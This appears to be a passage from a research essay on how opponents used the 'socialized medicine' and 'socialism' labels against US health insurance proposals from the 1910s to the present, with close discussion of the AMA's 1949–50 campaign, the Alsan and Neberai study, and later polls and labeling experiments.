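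Congress then passed a weaker law, the Kerr-Mills Act, which supporters of the Forand bill thought inadequate. The AMA cooperated in drafting it, and the House approved it by 381 to 23. Like the Forand bill, Kerr-Mills paid for medical care with federal money, but the states ran the program, and it covered only elderly people who could show that they couldn't afford their medical bills.

President John F. Kennedy, who took office in January 1961, wanted the broader plan. The AMA's response that year included Operation Coffee Cup. Members of the association's Women's Auxiliary, mostly doctors' wives, invited friends and neighbors for coffee, played them a record and asked them to write to Congress. The letters were meant to look like the spontaneous opinions of ordinary citizens. The record was *Ronald Reagan Speaks Out Against Socialized Medicine*, a ten-minute talk by the actor and future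 president.

Reagan had a difficult case to make, because the bill covered only some of the costs of the elderly and would not make doctors government employees. So he talked mainly about what would follow it. He said medicine was one of the "traditional methods of imposing statism or socialism on a people" (quoted in Rosenblatt), because few people want to oppose care for those who can't afford it. He said Americans had rejected socialized medicine when Truman proposed it openly, and its supporters were now introducing it gradually. He quoted Forand as saying that they only needed to get a foot inside the door. He warned that government would next tell doctors where to practice, and eventually tell young people what work to do. He also argued that Kerr-Mills and private insurance had made the bill unnecessary.

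The talk began with a prediction attributed to Norman Thomas, the longtime leader of the Socialist Party, that Americans would adopt socialism under the name of liberalism. Nobody has found a source for it, and Thomas probably never said it. Opponents of public health insurance also relied on the false Lenin quotation.

By this time the AMA faced a much better organized opponent. Time's *The Administration Squared Off* reported that Kennedy had put a team of aides in the White House to coordinate the effort and write speeches and broadcasts. Organized groups of older people had increased from 4,000 in 1957 to 7,000 in 1961. The AMA's president complained of "a massive propaganda blitz" by the administration, and Time agreed.

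Kennedy did not get the bill through Congress. After his death, President Lyndon Johnson promised during the 1964 campaign to seek it, and Democrats made it the first bill in each house of the new Congress, according to Congressional Digest's *The 1965 Medicare Debate* (2004). According to a Columbia University lecture, the AMA spent about $1 million against the bill in the first three months of 1965, much of it to promote the association's own alternative, Eldercare. Eldercare would have covered more kinds of care than the administration's bill, including doctors' fees and drugs, but only for elderly people who needed financial help.

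The tactic partly backfired. The AMA made Medicare's omission of doctors' fees more obvious by advertising it. Republicans had drafted a voluntary plan that covered doctors' services. Wilbur Mills, the Arkansas Democrat who chaired the Ways and Means Committee, combined this plan with the administration's bill, so the final law covered more than the bill the AMA had set out to stop.

The committee approved the bill by 17 to 8, after rejecting the Forand bill by the same margin in 1960. When the House passed its version in April, the Los Angeles Times wrote that Congress had always refused such a bill until then for fear of "a one-way street to socialized medicine". The final bill passed the House by 307 to 116 on July 27 and the Senate by 70 to 24 the next day. Seventy House Republicans voted for it. Johnson signed it on July 30 in Truman's home town of Independence, Missouri, with Truman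 beside him.

The result was less certain than these margins suggest. In April the House had rejected a Republican substitute, which would have made the whole program voluntary, by only 236 to 191. If 23 members had changed sides, the substitute would have won.

### Why the label failed in 1965

The 1964 election is the simplest explanation for Medicare's passage. Johnson won by a landslide, and Democrats ended up with about twice as many seats as Republicans in each house of Congress. The balance on the Ways and Means Committee also shifted away from southern Democrats, who had often voted with Republicans against such programs. The Forand bill, which failed in 1960, would have covered much the same people in much the same way. The AMA was still calling the idea socialized medicine in 1965, but many of the members who had voted against it were no longer in Congress.

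A Democratic Congress was not enough by itself, though, since Truman had one in 1949 and 1950 and his plan still failed. It would have covered nearly everyone, which made it expensive and gave working people with private insurance something to lose. The AMA argued that private insurance was growing fast enough to solve the problem. This was believable for workers, because the share of Americans with some health insurance rose from a quarter to about 60 percent between 1946 and 1950, though the coverage was often thin. But insurers regarded retired people as bad risks, so the argument was not believable for them. The AMA therefore lost its best practical argument against the narrower bill and had to rely more on the label "socialized medicine."

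It is harder to know how much Social Security's popularity mattered. By 1965 the program had been collecting payroll contributions and paying pensions for decades, and many voters had parents who depended on it. An opponent who called Medicare socialism was attacking an extension of a program that most listeners liked, and the experiment by Ozer and colleagues suggests that people don't easily accept "socialist" as a label for something they like. Congress had already added disability benefits to Social Security in 1956 over the AMA's objections. But the link to Social Security can't have been decisive either, because the Forand bill had the same link and failed, as did Truman's plan, which he had also presented as an extension of social insurance.

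The label probably failed under Johnson because several conditions came together. Truman had a friendly party in Congress but proposed a very broad plan, and Forand's narrow plan faced a hostile committee. Johnson had a narrow plan, a large majority, unions that treated the bill as their own, and thousands of organized groups of older people. Hospitals had also begun to break with the doctors. The American Hospital Association favored the Social Security approach for a time in 1958 because its members were struggling with elderly patients who couldn't pay.

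### From "Harry and Louise" to Medicare for All

President Bill Clinton's 1993 plan would have guaranteed coverage to everyone, mostly through private insurers. The best-known attack on it came from the Health Insurance Association of America, a trade group that had also opposed the Forand bill. Its television advertisements showed a couple called Harry and Louise worrying about a government takeover and, according to the Los Angeles Times, ended with "They choose. We lose". The advertisements did not use the words "socialized medicine", so opponents could evidently raise the fear of government control without that label. The plan failed in 1994 although Democrats held both houses of Congress.

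The phrase came back in the 2007–08 presidential primaries. Romney used it for Hillary Clinton's plan, which would have required everyone to have insurance but kept private insurers. He had signed a Massachusetts law with the same kind of requirement the year before. Rudolph Giuliani, another Republican candidate, applied the phrase to the plans of all the leading Democrats, including Barack Obama's, which had no such requirement for adults. Hundley (2007) rated Giuliani's charge against the Clinton plan false in the fact-check *Pure hyperbole*. Giuliani also used the label against a bill to enlarge a children's insurance program (Boffey, 2007, *The Socialists Are Coming! The Socialists Are Coming!*).

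Neither man won the nomination, and Obama won the presidency, but these results are weak evidence that the label hurt them or failed to help them. Both were competing for Republican voters against rivals who did not support Clinton's plan either. A poll in early 2008 found that the label still angered Republicans but no longer put off most Democrats and independents.

Obama took office in 2009 with strong public support for health reform. His bill, which became the Affordable Care Act, expanded Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, and helped others buy private insurance. But Republicans called it a "government takeover" and socialized medicine, and some claimed that "death panels" would decide who received care. These attacks may well have turned people against the bill, which a majority of the public opposed by March 2010. Congress passed it that month without a single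 Republican vote, and Republicans narrowly failed to repeal its main parts in 2017.

Supporters of a single public insurer have since answered the label by calling their proposal "Medicare for All", after the program that Reagan had described as a step toward socialism. According to an article republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that favors such a system, voters know this name better in some ways than "socialized medicine" or "single-payer", though politicians use it for several different plans. With this name, supporters can ask voters to judge the proposal by a program that already exists, which Truman could not do in 1949. Bernie Sanders, its leading advocate, also calls himself a democratic socialist, which makes the accusation of socialism less damaging to him but easier for opponents to repeat.

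Opponents still call single-payer insurance socialist, and Congress has not passed it, but the AMA's opposition has softened. In 2019, its members voted only narrowly to keep opposing a single-payer system, and the association left an industry coalition against Medicare for All, Knoll reports.

### What a handful of cases can show

| Proposal | Main users of the label | What they called it | Other important conditions | Result |
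|---|---|---|---|---|
| State insurance bills, 1915–20 | Doctors, insurers, newspapers | German, state socialism | War with Germany; unions divided; uncertain cost | No state adopted it |
| Costs committee report, 1932 | AMA, some newspapers | Socialized medicine, "medical soviets" | Committee divided; most doctors opposed | Not adopted at the time |
| Truman's plan, 1945–50 | AMA and allied groups | Socialized medicine | No clear majority; fear of communism; private insurance growing | Failed |
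| Medicare, 1957–65 | AMA, Reagan | Socialized medicine | Only the elderly covered; active unions; 1964 landslide | Failed in 1960, passed in 1965 |
| Clinton plan, 1993–94 | Insurers | Government control, usually without the old phrase | Broad and complicated plan | Failed |
| Democratic plans, 2007–08 | Republican candidates | Socialized medicine | Party primaries, no bill to vote on | No direct test |
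| Affordable Care Act, 2009–10 | Republican politicians | "Government takeover", socialized medicine | Large Democratic majorities; private insurers kept | Passed |
| Medicare for All, since 2016 | Republican politicians | Socialism | Democrats divided; high public cost | Not passed |

A hostile label was present in almost every row, so it can't explain why some proposals passed and others failed. A better comparison would need major health bills that nobody labeled. Kerr-Mills comes closest to being one. The AMA helped write it, and it passed the House almost without opposition. But its easy passage can't show that a bill does better without a label, because Kerr-Mills also had no powerful opponent. Groups put hostile labels on bills they are already fighting, and those bills would have had a harder time even without the label.

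Even the defeats are weaker evidence of the label's power than they seem, because most bills fail. The Social Security Administration estimates that Congress kills about 90 percent of the bills introduced in any session. Of the four national plans that presidents formally pushed while opponents attacked them as "socialized medicine", two became law: Medicare and the Affordable Care Act. Four cases are too few to show that the label was harmless, but they make it hard to argue that it usually defeated the plans.

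The famous cases are also an incomplete sample. Opponents used the phrase against prenatal care in the 1920s and 1930s, according to Oberlander. In the late 1940s it nearly stopped the Framingham Heart Study, a long-term study of heart disease in a Massachusetts town, and the study's director had to assure local doctors that the government would not take their patients. The study went ahead and identified major risk factors for heart disease. Historians of health reform have less reason to write about small projects that the label failed to stop, so the record probably overstates how effective the label was.

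The cases are more useful for predicting who will object. From the 1910s to 1965, organized doctors and insurers, who feared for their income and independence, did most of the labeling, which fits the prediction that groups with a stake would lead. By 2007 the most prominent users were Republican candidates, whose incomes were not at risk. Truman's defeat therefore suggests that a hostile label will first appear in an industry's advertising, but the 2007 example suggests it will first appear in a party primary.

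## The measured effect of the doctors' campaign against Truman's plan

Comparing places where the same campaign was heavier or lighter can reveal more about a label's effect than comparing proposals. Alsan and Neberai (2024) compared places this way for the AMA's campaign of 1949 and 1950 in *Why Doesn't the United States Have National Health Insurance?*, which was revised in July 2025 and published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2026. They found that where the campaign was heavier, support for Truman's plan fell further and private insurance grew faster.

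### The campaign

Truman's victory in November 1948 alarmed the AMA, whose president-elect spoke of "Armageddon". The association imposed its special levy on members to raise $3.5 million and hired Campaigns, Inc., the first American firm to specialize in political public relations. The New Republic put the contract at $100,000 a year. Clem Whitaker and Leone Baxter had founded the firm in California and won 58 of their 63 state contests. They had worked for the California Medical Association against Earl Warren's health insurance plan, the first version of which lost in the state assembly by 39 votes to 38.

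In a 1969 interview, Oscar Ewing recalled a conversation from about twenty years earlier in which Whitaker explained his method. Ewing ran the Federal Security Agency at the time and was the administration's leading advocate of national health insurance. He said Whitaker told him, "First you have to give the program a bad name", and that the name would be "socialized medicine", a label doctors had already used for years, because Americans disliked socialism. Ewing had been a target of the campaign and was speaking long afterward, so the wording may not be exact, but his account matches what the firm did.

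In their 1949 strategy paper, Whitaker and Baxter wrote that they also wanted "to put a permanent stop to the agitation" for compulsory insurance. They thought the most important step was to enroll Americans in private plans, since people who already had insurance would have less reason to want a public scheme.

The firm concentrated on voters and expected them to put pressure on Congress. Baxter said in 1951 that there was no need to buttonhole a senator who would "hear from home". The firm sent doctors about 50 million printed items, including posters, cartoons and pamphlets such as *The Voluntary Way Is the American Way*. It asked the doctors to warn patients about socialized medicine and encourage them to join a private plan. Doctors ran some of these plans, so they were partly promoting their own product.

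Doctors also took ready-made resolutions to local clubs, which passed them and sent them to Congress. One Kiwanis club forgot to delete the firm's note suggesting that it adapt the text to its own policies.

The newspaper advertising came later, in October 1950. In a full-page advertisement with a bald eagle, the AMA asked "Who Runs America?", called national health insurance an "un-American excursion into State Socialism", and thanked the public for having already rejected the plan. According to The New Republic, the AMA had budgeted $1.11 million for two weeks of advertising, about half of it for newspapers and most of the rest for radio and magazines. This advertising came too late to explain why the bill stalled in 1949, though it may have influenced the midterm elections in November 1950.

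The AMA also wrote to 23,000 corporations and 7,000 retailers asking for supporting advertisements. About 60 percent of the newspapers that ran the eagle advertisement also ran some of these, typically three to an issue. Drugstores and other businesses related to medicine bought many of them, but so did banks and clothing shops. Alsan and Neberai put the cost of this allied advertising at $19 million, or about $240 million in today's money. They take the figure from the New Republic article, which appeared at the start of October 1950, before most of the advertisements had run. It is therefore a forecast by a magazine that opposed the campaign, and nobody seems to have totaled the actual spending.

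Truman's side had nothing comparable. The administration considered a publicity campaign but never ran one, partly because it worried about the rules on lobbying by the executive branch. A private group, the Committee for the Nation's Health, published pamphlets, but it had far less money and no firm like Campaigns, Inc. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 had restricted political spending by unions.

In September 1950 the business magazine Fortune concluded that corporate advertising for free enterprise, which used much the same language as the AMA's campaign, was "not worth a damn". It argued that the message was too abstract and that readers resented being taught how to be good Americans.

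### Comparing heavier and lighter doses

To find out whether the AMA's money had any effect, Alsan and Neberai first had to measure how much of the campaign each place received. They used the firm's own records, including invoices that listed the newspapers it had paid. Their measure has two parts:

exposure = (pamphlets per person × share of doctors in the AMA) + (advertisements per person × share of adults likely to read a newspaper)

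For the first part, the researchers assumed that pamphlets did more where more doctors belonged to the AMA, because members were likely to hand them out. Suppose two states each received 20 pamphlets for every 100 people. If 80 percent of doctors in one state were members and 60 percent in the other, the first state scores 16 and the second 12. For the second part, the researchers counted adults with more than five years of schooling as likely readers, but for opinion polls they used whether each respondent had finished high school. They then put the two parts on a common scale so that each counted equally.

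The results are per standard deviation of exposure, a measure of how much places typically differ from the average. One standard deviation here is roughly one more pamphlet or advertisement for every ten people.

The study then compared changes over time, using yearly private insurance enrollment in each state from 1946 to 1954 and 6,465 answers from seven Gallup polls, two taken before the campaign and five during it. Before the campaign, 68 percent of respondents with a recorded opinion supported the plan. In the simplest version of the estimate, support then fell by about 25 points in places with average exposure to the campaign and by about 32 points in places with exposure one standard deviation above average. The extra 7 points are the drop this method attributes to the campaign.

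It does not show what caused the 25-point fall common to both kinds of place. The campaign may have caused much of that fall, because it reached every state. The fall could also have come from the Cold War, the growth of private insurance or changes in Gallup's questions. In April 1946 Gallup described the bill without the word "compulsory", but every question in the later polls used it.

For the 7 points to measure the campaign's effect, opinion in the heavily exposed places must otherwise have changed in step with opinion elsewhere. Nobody can observe that directly, but Alsan and Neberai ran several checks:

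- *Earlier trends.* From 1946 to 1948, private insurance grew at about the same rate whatever a state's later exposure. The evidence on opinion is much thinner, since two polls allow only one earlier change to compare. That change showed no clear difference.
- *Other explanations.* The results changed little when they accounted for income, union membership, purchases of war bonds, New Deal spending, and radio and television ownership. They also held without California, where the firm had already campaigned.
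- *Anti-communism in general.* In the month before the eagle appeared, fewer than 1 percent of other advertisements in the same newspapers used words such as "socialism", "freedom" or "American way". About 90 percent of the campaign's advertisements did. Exposure also didn't go with a change in people's views of Russia. This last check is weak, because views of Russia had already differed with exposure in the polls before 1949.

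The advertising half of the measure may also reflect differences between towns that had nothing to do with the campaign. The New Republic reported that the eagle advertisement went to about 11,000 newspapers, which the organizers described as every genuine daily and weekly in the country. If that's roughly right, places differed mainly in how many newspapers people bought and how many local businesses joined in. Both could depend on how prosperous or conservative a town's merchants were, for example.

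### Opinion and insurance

| Outcome | Change with one standard deviation more exposure | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Support for Truman's plan | 5 to 7.5 points lower | 68% before the campaign |
| Enrollment in private medical insurance | 2 to 2.6 points higher | 3.4% of the population before |
| Civic groups that passed resolutions | 4.6 more per 100,000 people | Average of 13.8 |
| Republican remarks on health insurance that opposed the plan | 3.7 points more | 86% of such remarks |
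| Republican votes against promoting Ewing's agency | No clear change in votes cast; 5.3 points more with absent members' recorded positions | |
| Republican share of the county vote for the House | No clear change | |

Alsan and Neberai estimate that support for the plan averaged about 6 points lower across the later polls in places more exposed to the campaign. This gap is about two-thirds as large as the difference between union and non-union households. People in more exposed places were no more likely to have heard of the plan, so the campaign apparently changed what people thought of it without making it better known. A hostile label should have this effect, but a good argument about taxes could have it too.

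The effect was stronger among men, people in cities and people who had voted Republican. The Republican result fits the idea that labels work as party cues. It fits the weighting and transfer explanations about as well, because Republicans were probably already warier of government control.

The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. Among 100 people, one additional printed item for every ten people would mean about ten more pamphlets or advertisements and five to seven fewer supporters, which is an extraordinarily large effect for so little printed material. The exposure measure probably also captures parts of the campaign that were never billed, such as conversations with doctors, or differences between places that were unrelated to the AMA.

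When Alsan and Neberai counted only the printed material, without adjusting for AMA membership or education, the effect on opinion shrank to less than 1 point and was indistinguishable from zero. The opinion result therefore depends on the adjustments. They are reasonable, but the one for education is risky because it allows only for a fixed difference between people who had finished high school and people who hadn't. If high school graduates turned against the plan after 1948 for reasons other than the campaign, the main estimate could still include part of that change in the campaign's effect.

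The timing is also a problem, because three of the five later polls took place in 1949, before the eagle advertisement had run anywhere. For those polls, half of the exposure measure records advertising that people had not yet seen. The October advertising therefore could not have caused the early decline, though pamphlets and doctors could have.

In one check, Alsan and Neberai allowed for the possibility that, even without the campaign, opinion in more exposed places might have diverged from opinion elsewhere by as much as it had before the campaign. The effect was still negative, but its size could have been anywhere from about 1 to 19 points.

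The evidence on private insurance is stronger because it includes three years of earlier data and the estimate barely changes when the measure of exposure includes only printed material. One standard deviation of exposure accounts for about 20 percent of the growth in enrollment between 1949 and 1954, similar to the effect of a 7 percent rise in income per person. Alsan and Neberai estimate that this amounts to 13 million new enrollees, but that total adds 4.4 million enrollments in medical insurance to 8.5 million in hospital insurance. Many people had both, so the number of individuals was probably well below 13 million. The hospital figure also assumes that the campaign had the same proportional effect on hospital insurance as on medical insurance, which is the kind they studied.

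### What reached Congress

The House committee that received the resolutions kept 225 petitions favoring private health insurance. Alsan and Neberai found only about a dozen each on the Korean conflict and on strengthening the United Nations. Many of the health petitions closely followed the firm's template. Members of Congress could therefore see what looked like widespread opposition among their constituents, whether or not they knew who had drafted the petitions.

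The language of Congress also changed. "Socialized medicine" first became common in the Congressional Record in 1949, and its use rose again in each later debate over health reform. But opponents in Congress used "compulsory" even more often. Alsan and Neberai used a language model, GPT-4o, to pick out the main phrases in legislators' remarks. Among opponents, "compulsory health insurance" came up 168 times and "socialized medicine" 82 times. After the campaign began, "compulsory" also replaced "national" and "government" as the usual adjective for health insurance.

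Truman's plan was compulsory, so his rebuttal of "socialized medicine" did not help him against the word "compulsory". A hostile label may last longer if it is true but sounds unpleasant.

The campaign's effects on individual legislators were modest. Republicans from places more exposed to it were somewhat more likely to oppose the plan when they spoke about health insurance, and their language was slightly closer to the campaign's. Democrats showed no clear change, although they mentioned the AMA far more often than Republicans did, frequently to complain about its influence. These comparisons come from a single period, with no data from before the campaign, so they may partly reflect conservative districts electing conservative Republicans. In a later abstract, Alsan and Neberai write only that such findings "suggest" an influence on policymaking.

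The evidence on votes is weaker still. Truman's plan never reached the floor, so Alsan and Neberai used votes on a proposal to turn Ewing's agency into a Cabinet department, which the AMA also opposed. Exposure to the campaign had no clear effect on votes cast in person. An effect appeared among Republicans only when the count included absent members who had recorded their positions, often by pairing with a member on the other side. Members might also have supported the new department but opposed Truman's insurance plan, or the reverse.

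Alsan and Neberai found no convincing effect of the campaign on the Republican share of the vote in House elections. This result is hard to interpret because counties with more exposure to the campaign were already voting differently before it began. The AMA did win over the Republican Party. The party's 1952 platform opposed "federal compulsory health insurance", and Whitaker and Baxter later ran a doctors' committee for its presidential candidate, Dwight Eisenhower. AMA members were about five times as likely as other doctors to donate to the committee.

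This evidence does not show that the campaign defeated the bill, which lacked a clear majority in Congress anyway. But the campaign probably made it harder for supporters to build a majority later.

### Two advocates with unequal resources

Alsan and Neberai explain the campaign with a simple formal model. An advocate for private industry sends messages that national health insurance would harm society, while an advocate for the public sector sends messages that it would help. Each sends as many messages as it can afford, and legislators do what the typical voter wants.

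The voter supports the plan if

x + δ × (1 − 2p) > ½

Here x is how much the plan would benefit the voter personally, from 0 to 1. The term δ is the size of the possible benefit or harm to society, up to ½, and p is the probability the voter gives to harm. The voter starts with no opinion, so p is ½. After m₀ hostile messages and m₁ friendly ones,

p = (1 + m₀) / (2 + m₀ + m₁)

A voter with x = 0.55 and δ = 0.3 supports the plan before any messages, when the left side of the first formula is 0.55. After seven hostile messages and one friendly one, p rises to 0.8 and the left side falls to 0.37, so the voter opposes the plan. If the voter had received seven friendly messages as well as seven hostile ones, p would have stayed at ½ and the voter would still have supported the plan. So in the model, the gap in spending between the two sides matters more than their total spending.

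Industry's second advantage is that it can sell private insurance now, while the public advocate can't offer anything until Congress passes a law. If buying private insurance lowers x from 0.55 to 0.45, the voter opposes the plan even if both sides send the same number of messages.

The typical voter in the model has an x of exactly ½, so any imbalance in messages decides the outcome and the richer side always wins. In practice, the richer side can lose, as the AMA did over Medicare. The model also assumes that voters treat every copy of a message as new evidence and never discount it because someone paid for it. It gives them no starting opinion, although about two-thirds of Gallup's respondents supported Truman's plan before the campaign.

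In the model, the content and source of a message make no difference. "This will raise your taxes" moves the voter exactly as far as "this is socialism", and a doctor is no more persuasive than a billboard. Because the model can account for the main findings without including labels, those findings can't show that a label was necessary.

### The word and everything around it

Every place that got more of the campaign got more of all its parts: the word "socialism", the family doctor's advice, the paid repetition and the offer of private insurance. Alsan and Neberai therefore estimate the combined effect of these parts. Their results still provide evidence on some of the eight features that might make a label stick, especially the trusted messenger and the alternative.

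Pamphlets were associated with larger gains in private insurance where more doctors belonged to the AMA, as we would expect if people listened to their doctors. But this is evidence about what patients bought, and a patient might follow a doctor's advice on insurance while ignoring the doctor's politics. AI developers would have trouble copying this part of the campaign, because most people don't have a personal relationship with anyone at an AI company like the one they have with their doctor.

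The campaign did help to sell private insurance, and people who had it were less likely to want a public plan. In April 1946, before the AMA hired the firm, people with a private health plan were already 13 percentage points less likely than others to want the government to run health insurance. But new enrollment can explain only a little of the drop in support. One standard deviation more exposure to the campaign raised enrollment in private medical plans by about 2 percentage points. If each new member became 13 points less likely to support Truman's plan, total support would fall by about 0.3 points, compared with the estimated 5 to 7.5. Including hospital insurance might double or triple that figure, but it would still be far below the estimate. People who hadn't enrolled could still have been reassured to hear that private insurance was available. If they weren't, most of the effect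 on opinion must have come from persuasion, with the private plans mattering more in the long run.

The campaign's spending also fits the theory, since the AMA and its allies vastly outspent the other side. But Alsan and Neberai had no local measure of the messages in favor of the plan, so they could not test whether the gap between the two sides mattered more than the total. It is therefore unclear what effect a similar campaign would have against opponents with rich donors, as in the contest between AI super PACs. Republicans in Congress picked up the campaign's language while Democrats did not, which is some evidence for the role of party.

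There is little evidence about the other features. Whitaker believed that people's existing dislike of socialism would carry over to the plan, but pollsters did not ask the same people about both. Health insurance was unfamiliar to many Americans, but there was no similar campaign against a familiar program for comparison. The places also did not differ in how well the label fitted the plan or in whether events contradicted it.

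The Harry and Louise advertisements against President Clinton's health plan didn't use the phrase "socialized medicine", so they allow a rough comparison with the AMA's campaign. In October 1993, while they were running, Gallup asked people whether they had come across any advertising about the plan. Those who had were 6 to 8 points less likely to support it, according to Alsan and Neberai. This is weak evidence that the advertising reduced support, because people who notice political advertisements differ from people who don't, and some of them may have seen advertisements in favor of the plan. To isolate the effect of the socialism label in 1949, the AMA would have had to give a randomly chosen half of its doctors a pamphlet that made the same case without mentioning socialism.

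## Surveys and experiments on "socialism" and other loaded names

The AMA never ran that experiment, but pollsters and political scientists have since run many like it, changing a name and keeping the rest of the question mostly the same. In most of them, a hostile name lowered support for a policy by only a few points. The effects were largest when the new name also changed what people thought they were judging.

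### Reactions to the words

In April 2019 KFF, a research organization that specializes in health policy, asked people whether they reacted positively or negatively to several names for public health insurance. KFF's *Public Opinion on Single-Payer, National Health Plans, and Expanding Access to Medicare* gives the shares who reacted positively:

| Name | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
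|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Medicare-for-all" | 63% | 83% | 59% | 39% |
| "Single-payer health insurance system" | 49% | 64% | 47% | 39% |
| "Socialized medicine" | 46% | 74% | 45% | 17% |

"Socialized medicine" and "single-payer" look about equally popular overall, but Republicans were 22 points less positive about "socialized medicine" than about "single-payer", while Democrats were 10 points more positive. Some of the Democrats' preference may reflect unfamiliarity, since 19 percent of all respondents had no opinion of "single-payer". KFF's *Medicare-for-All vs. Single Payer* (2016) describes an earlier poll in which Democrats were about as likely to be "very positive" about either name. The AMA used "socialized medicine" to frighten the whole country, but by 2019 the term mostly divided people by party.

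The phrase "socialized medicine" had already lost much of its force by early 2008, when Harvard researchers and the firm Harris Interactive surveyed more than 2,000 people. Two-thirds said they understood the phrase. Of those, 45 percent thought socialized medicine would make American health care better and 39 percent thought it would make it worse. Seventy percent of Republicans expected worse care, 70 percent of Democrats expected better, and independents leaned slightly toward better. Most also took the phrase to mean something mild. The Los Angeles Times reported that 79 percent of those who said they understood it thought it meant that government makes sure everyone has insurance, while only 32 percent thought it meant that government tells doctors what to do.

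"Socialism" on its own is still unpopular. In August 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 43 percent of Americans viewed it unfavorably, 31 percent viewed it favorably, and the rest didn't know. But most Democrats like it. Washington Examiner's *Socialism in practice means more power for the Trump administration, experts say* cites a CBS News poll in which 58 percent of them viewed socialism positively and 32 percent viewed capitalism positively. It also cites a series of polls in which the share of Democrats favorable to socialism rose from 50 percent in 2010 to 66 percent in 2025. Gallup found little change in either party up to 2018, according to Ozer and colleagues, so much of the rise may be recent. Nearly half of adults under 35 now view socialism favorably.

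Republican strategists seem to think "socialism" no longer works well by itself. Washington Examiner's *Memo urges Republicans to tie Democrats to communism* (2026) reports that a July 2026 memo advised House Republicans to tie socialism to communism, because voters find communism "far more dangerous and alarming".

### Disliking a word and opposing a policy

In 2019, only 17 percent of Republicans reacted positively to the term "socialized medicine", but in a KFF poll that January, 69 percent of Republicans said people aged 50 to 64 should be able to buy insurance through Medicare. The AMA had fought the creation of Medicare, calling it socialized medicine.

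Poll questions about a policy include details that a word alone doesn't, such as who would get what and perhaps who would pay. Someone may dislike the word without connecting it to the policy, or may connect the two and want the policy anyway. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 65 percent of Americans counted free health care for all as an example of socialism, twice the share who like socialism. But KFF's polls from 2017 to 2019 consistently found that 51 to 59 percent favored a single government health plan for everyone, so a fair number of people probably favor something they would call socialist if asked.

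People also apply the word to suit their tastes. In the same YouGov poll, 47 percent of Democrats called public libraries socialism, compared with 18 percent of Republicans. Democrats were also about twice as likely as Republicans to apply the word to fire departments and national parks. This fits Ozer, Sullivan and Van's argument that "socialism" mainly expresses approval or disapproval, since people who like socialism seem willing to credit it with things nearly everybody likes.

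Telling people what a plan would do can affect their support far more than changing its name. In January 2019, 71 percent of respondents told KFF they would favor a Medicare-for-all plan if they heard that it would guarantee health insurance as a right, but only 26 percent would if they heard that it would delay some tests and treatments. The questions were hypothetical and presented one argument at a time, which probably exaggerates the effect arguments have in a real debate. Still, this 45-point gap is much wider than the 17-point gap between "Medicare-for-all" and "socialized medicine".

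### Two experiments that found little effect

In the summer of 2019, Ozer, Sullivan and Van tested the word "socialist" in a survey of 800 people whose makeup matched the census. They first measured how much each person preferred socialism to capitalism, on a scale from −6 to +6, and asked which countries came to mind as socialist. People who disliked socialism named far more countries such as Russia, Cuba and North Korea, while those who liked it named slightly more countries such as Sweden and Denmark.

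The researchers then asked everyone how much they supported Social Security, welfare and free college. A random half read that these policies were popular in many socialist countries, and the other half read that they were popular in many capitalist countries. On a seven-point scale, average support was 0.03 points lower among those who read about socialist countries, with a margin of error of about 0.18. The experiment rules out a large effect, but not a drop of 0.2 points.

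Reading the word "socialist" did not lower support for the policies among the people who disliked socialism most; if anything, the estimate leaned slightly toward higher support. If dislike of socialism transferred to the policies, the drop should have been largest among these people. They already supported the policies less, by about 1.3 points, than people who had no preference between the two systems. A pollster who only compared people's views of socialism with their views of welfare would therefore have seen a strong link and might have wrongly concluded that the word itself lowered support.

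The label in this experiment was weak, because a policy can be popular in socialist countries without being socialist. So in a second study the researchers used an explicit attack. They recruited 530 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and showed each an invented news article criticizing the US government's Covid-19 stimulus law. One version blamed the law's failings on socialism, and the other blamed the same failings on capitalism.

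Readers were more likely to consider the article fair when it blamed the system they disliked. Among people who favored socialism, 82 percent thought the criticisms portrayed capitalism fairly, but only 18 percent thought the same criticisms portrayed socialism fairly. Among people who disliked socialism, the figures were 33 percent for capitalism and 50 percent for socialism. The choice of word made little difference to what the paper calls support for the stimulus.

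That last result is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers measured support by asking whether people approved of the government's response to the coronavirus and were satisfied with it. In 2020, with Donald Trump as president, this was close to asking whether they approved of Trump. Republicans rated the response higher than Democrats did, and people who disliked socialism rated it higher than people who liked socialism. A reader could have turned against the stimulus law without changing their mind about how Trump had handled the pandemic. The second study is good evidence that people accept or reject a label according to their existing loyalties, but poor evidence about whether the label changes support for a policy.

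Neither study included a group that saw no label. Ozer and colleagues argue that comparing "socialist" with "capitalist" should make any effect look bigger, because the two words move opinion in opposite directions. That's reasonable for people who like one system and dislike the other. But if both words lower support, perhaps by making a policy sound like a partisan fight, the comparison would hide that loss. Everyone in the second study read an attack, so we can't tell from the results whether the attack itself lowered support.

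The choice of policies matters more. Average support for the three welfare policies was above 5 out of 7, and Social Security had existed for more than eighty years. In theory, labels have the least effect where opinions are this settled. The first study shows that mentioning socialism hardly reduces support for policies people know and like, but not how it would affect support for a proposal most people had never heard of.

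### A poll that found a ten-point shift

In July 2019 the Tarrance Group, a polling firm, interviewed 1,000 registered voters in 30 congressional districts for the American Action Network, a center-right advocacy group. The network's slides, *Fighting Socialism* (2019), report a split-sample experiment in which the word "socialist" produced a net shift of 10 points toward conservatives.

Respondents chose between two outlooks. In one, conservatives in Congress wanted less regulation and more freedom and opportunity. In the other, liberals in Congress wanted government to have more control and to balance out inequality, which one version of the question labeled a "socialist agenda". With the label, 65 percent chose the conservatives and 26 percent the liberals. The changes printed on the slide imply a split of about 62 to 33 without it. The 10 points are the conservatives' gain of 3 plus the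 liberals' loss of 7.

If about 500 people saw each version, the margin of error on that net figure is roughly 11 points, so the shift could be due to chance. The slides also list much larger shifts in some subgroups, such as 20 points among Hispanic voters, but those figures are even less reliable because the groups were smaller.

The question also named no policy, which makes the sponsor's publicity misleading. American Action Network told the press in *New Survey Research* (2019) that the label increased opposition to "leading liberal policies". The Washington Times (2019) then reported that the pollsters had attached the label to policies such as the Green New Deal, a Democratic plan to address climate change and inequality together. It also reported that much of the shift came from Democrats. If that's right, it counts against the idea that the word works mainly as a party cue, because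 a cue should have made Democrats more loyal to the liberal side.

The sponsor had an interest in the answer. In its slides, it tells conservatives that they "must fight back", and Splinter's *Turns Out Socialism Polls Badly When You Tell People It'll Be Horrible* accused it of push-polling, which means using a survey to spread a message. A group like this can also try several wordings and publish the one that worked, though nobody has shown that it did so here. But the sponsor also advises conservatives to explain what the policies would do because the label isn't enough, which is a less convenient conclusion for a group fighting socialism by name.

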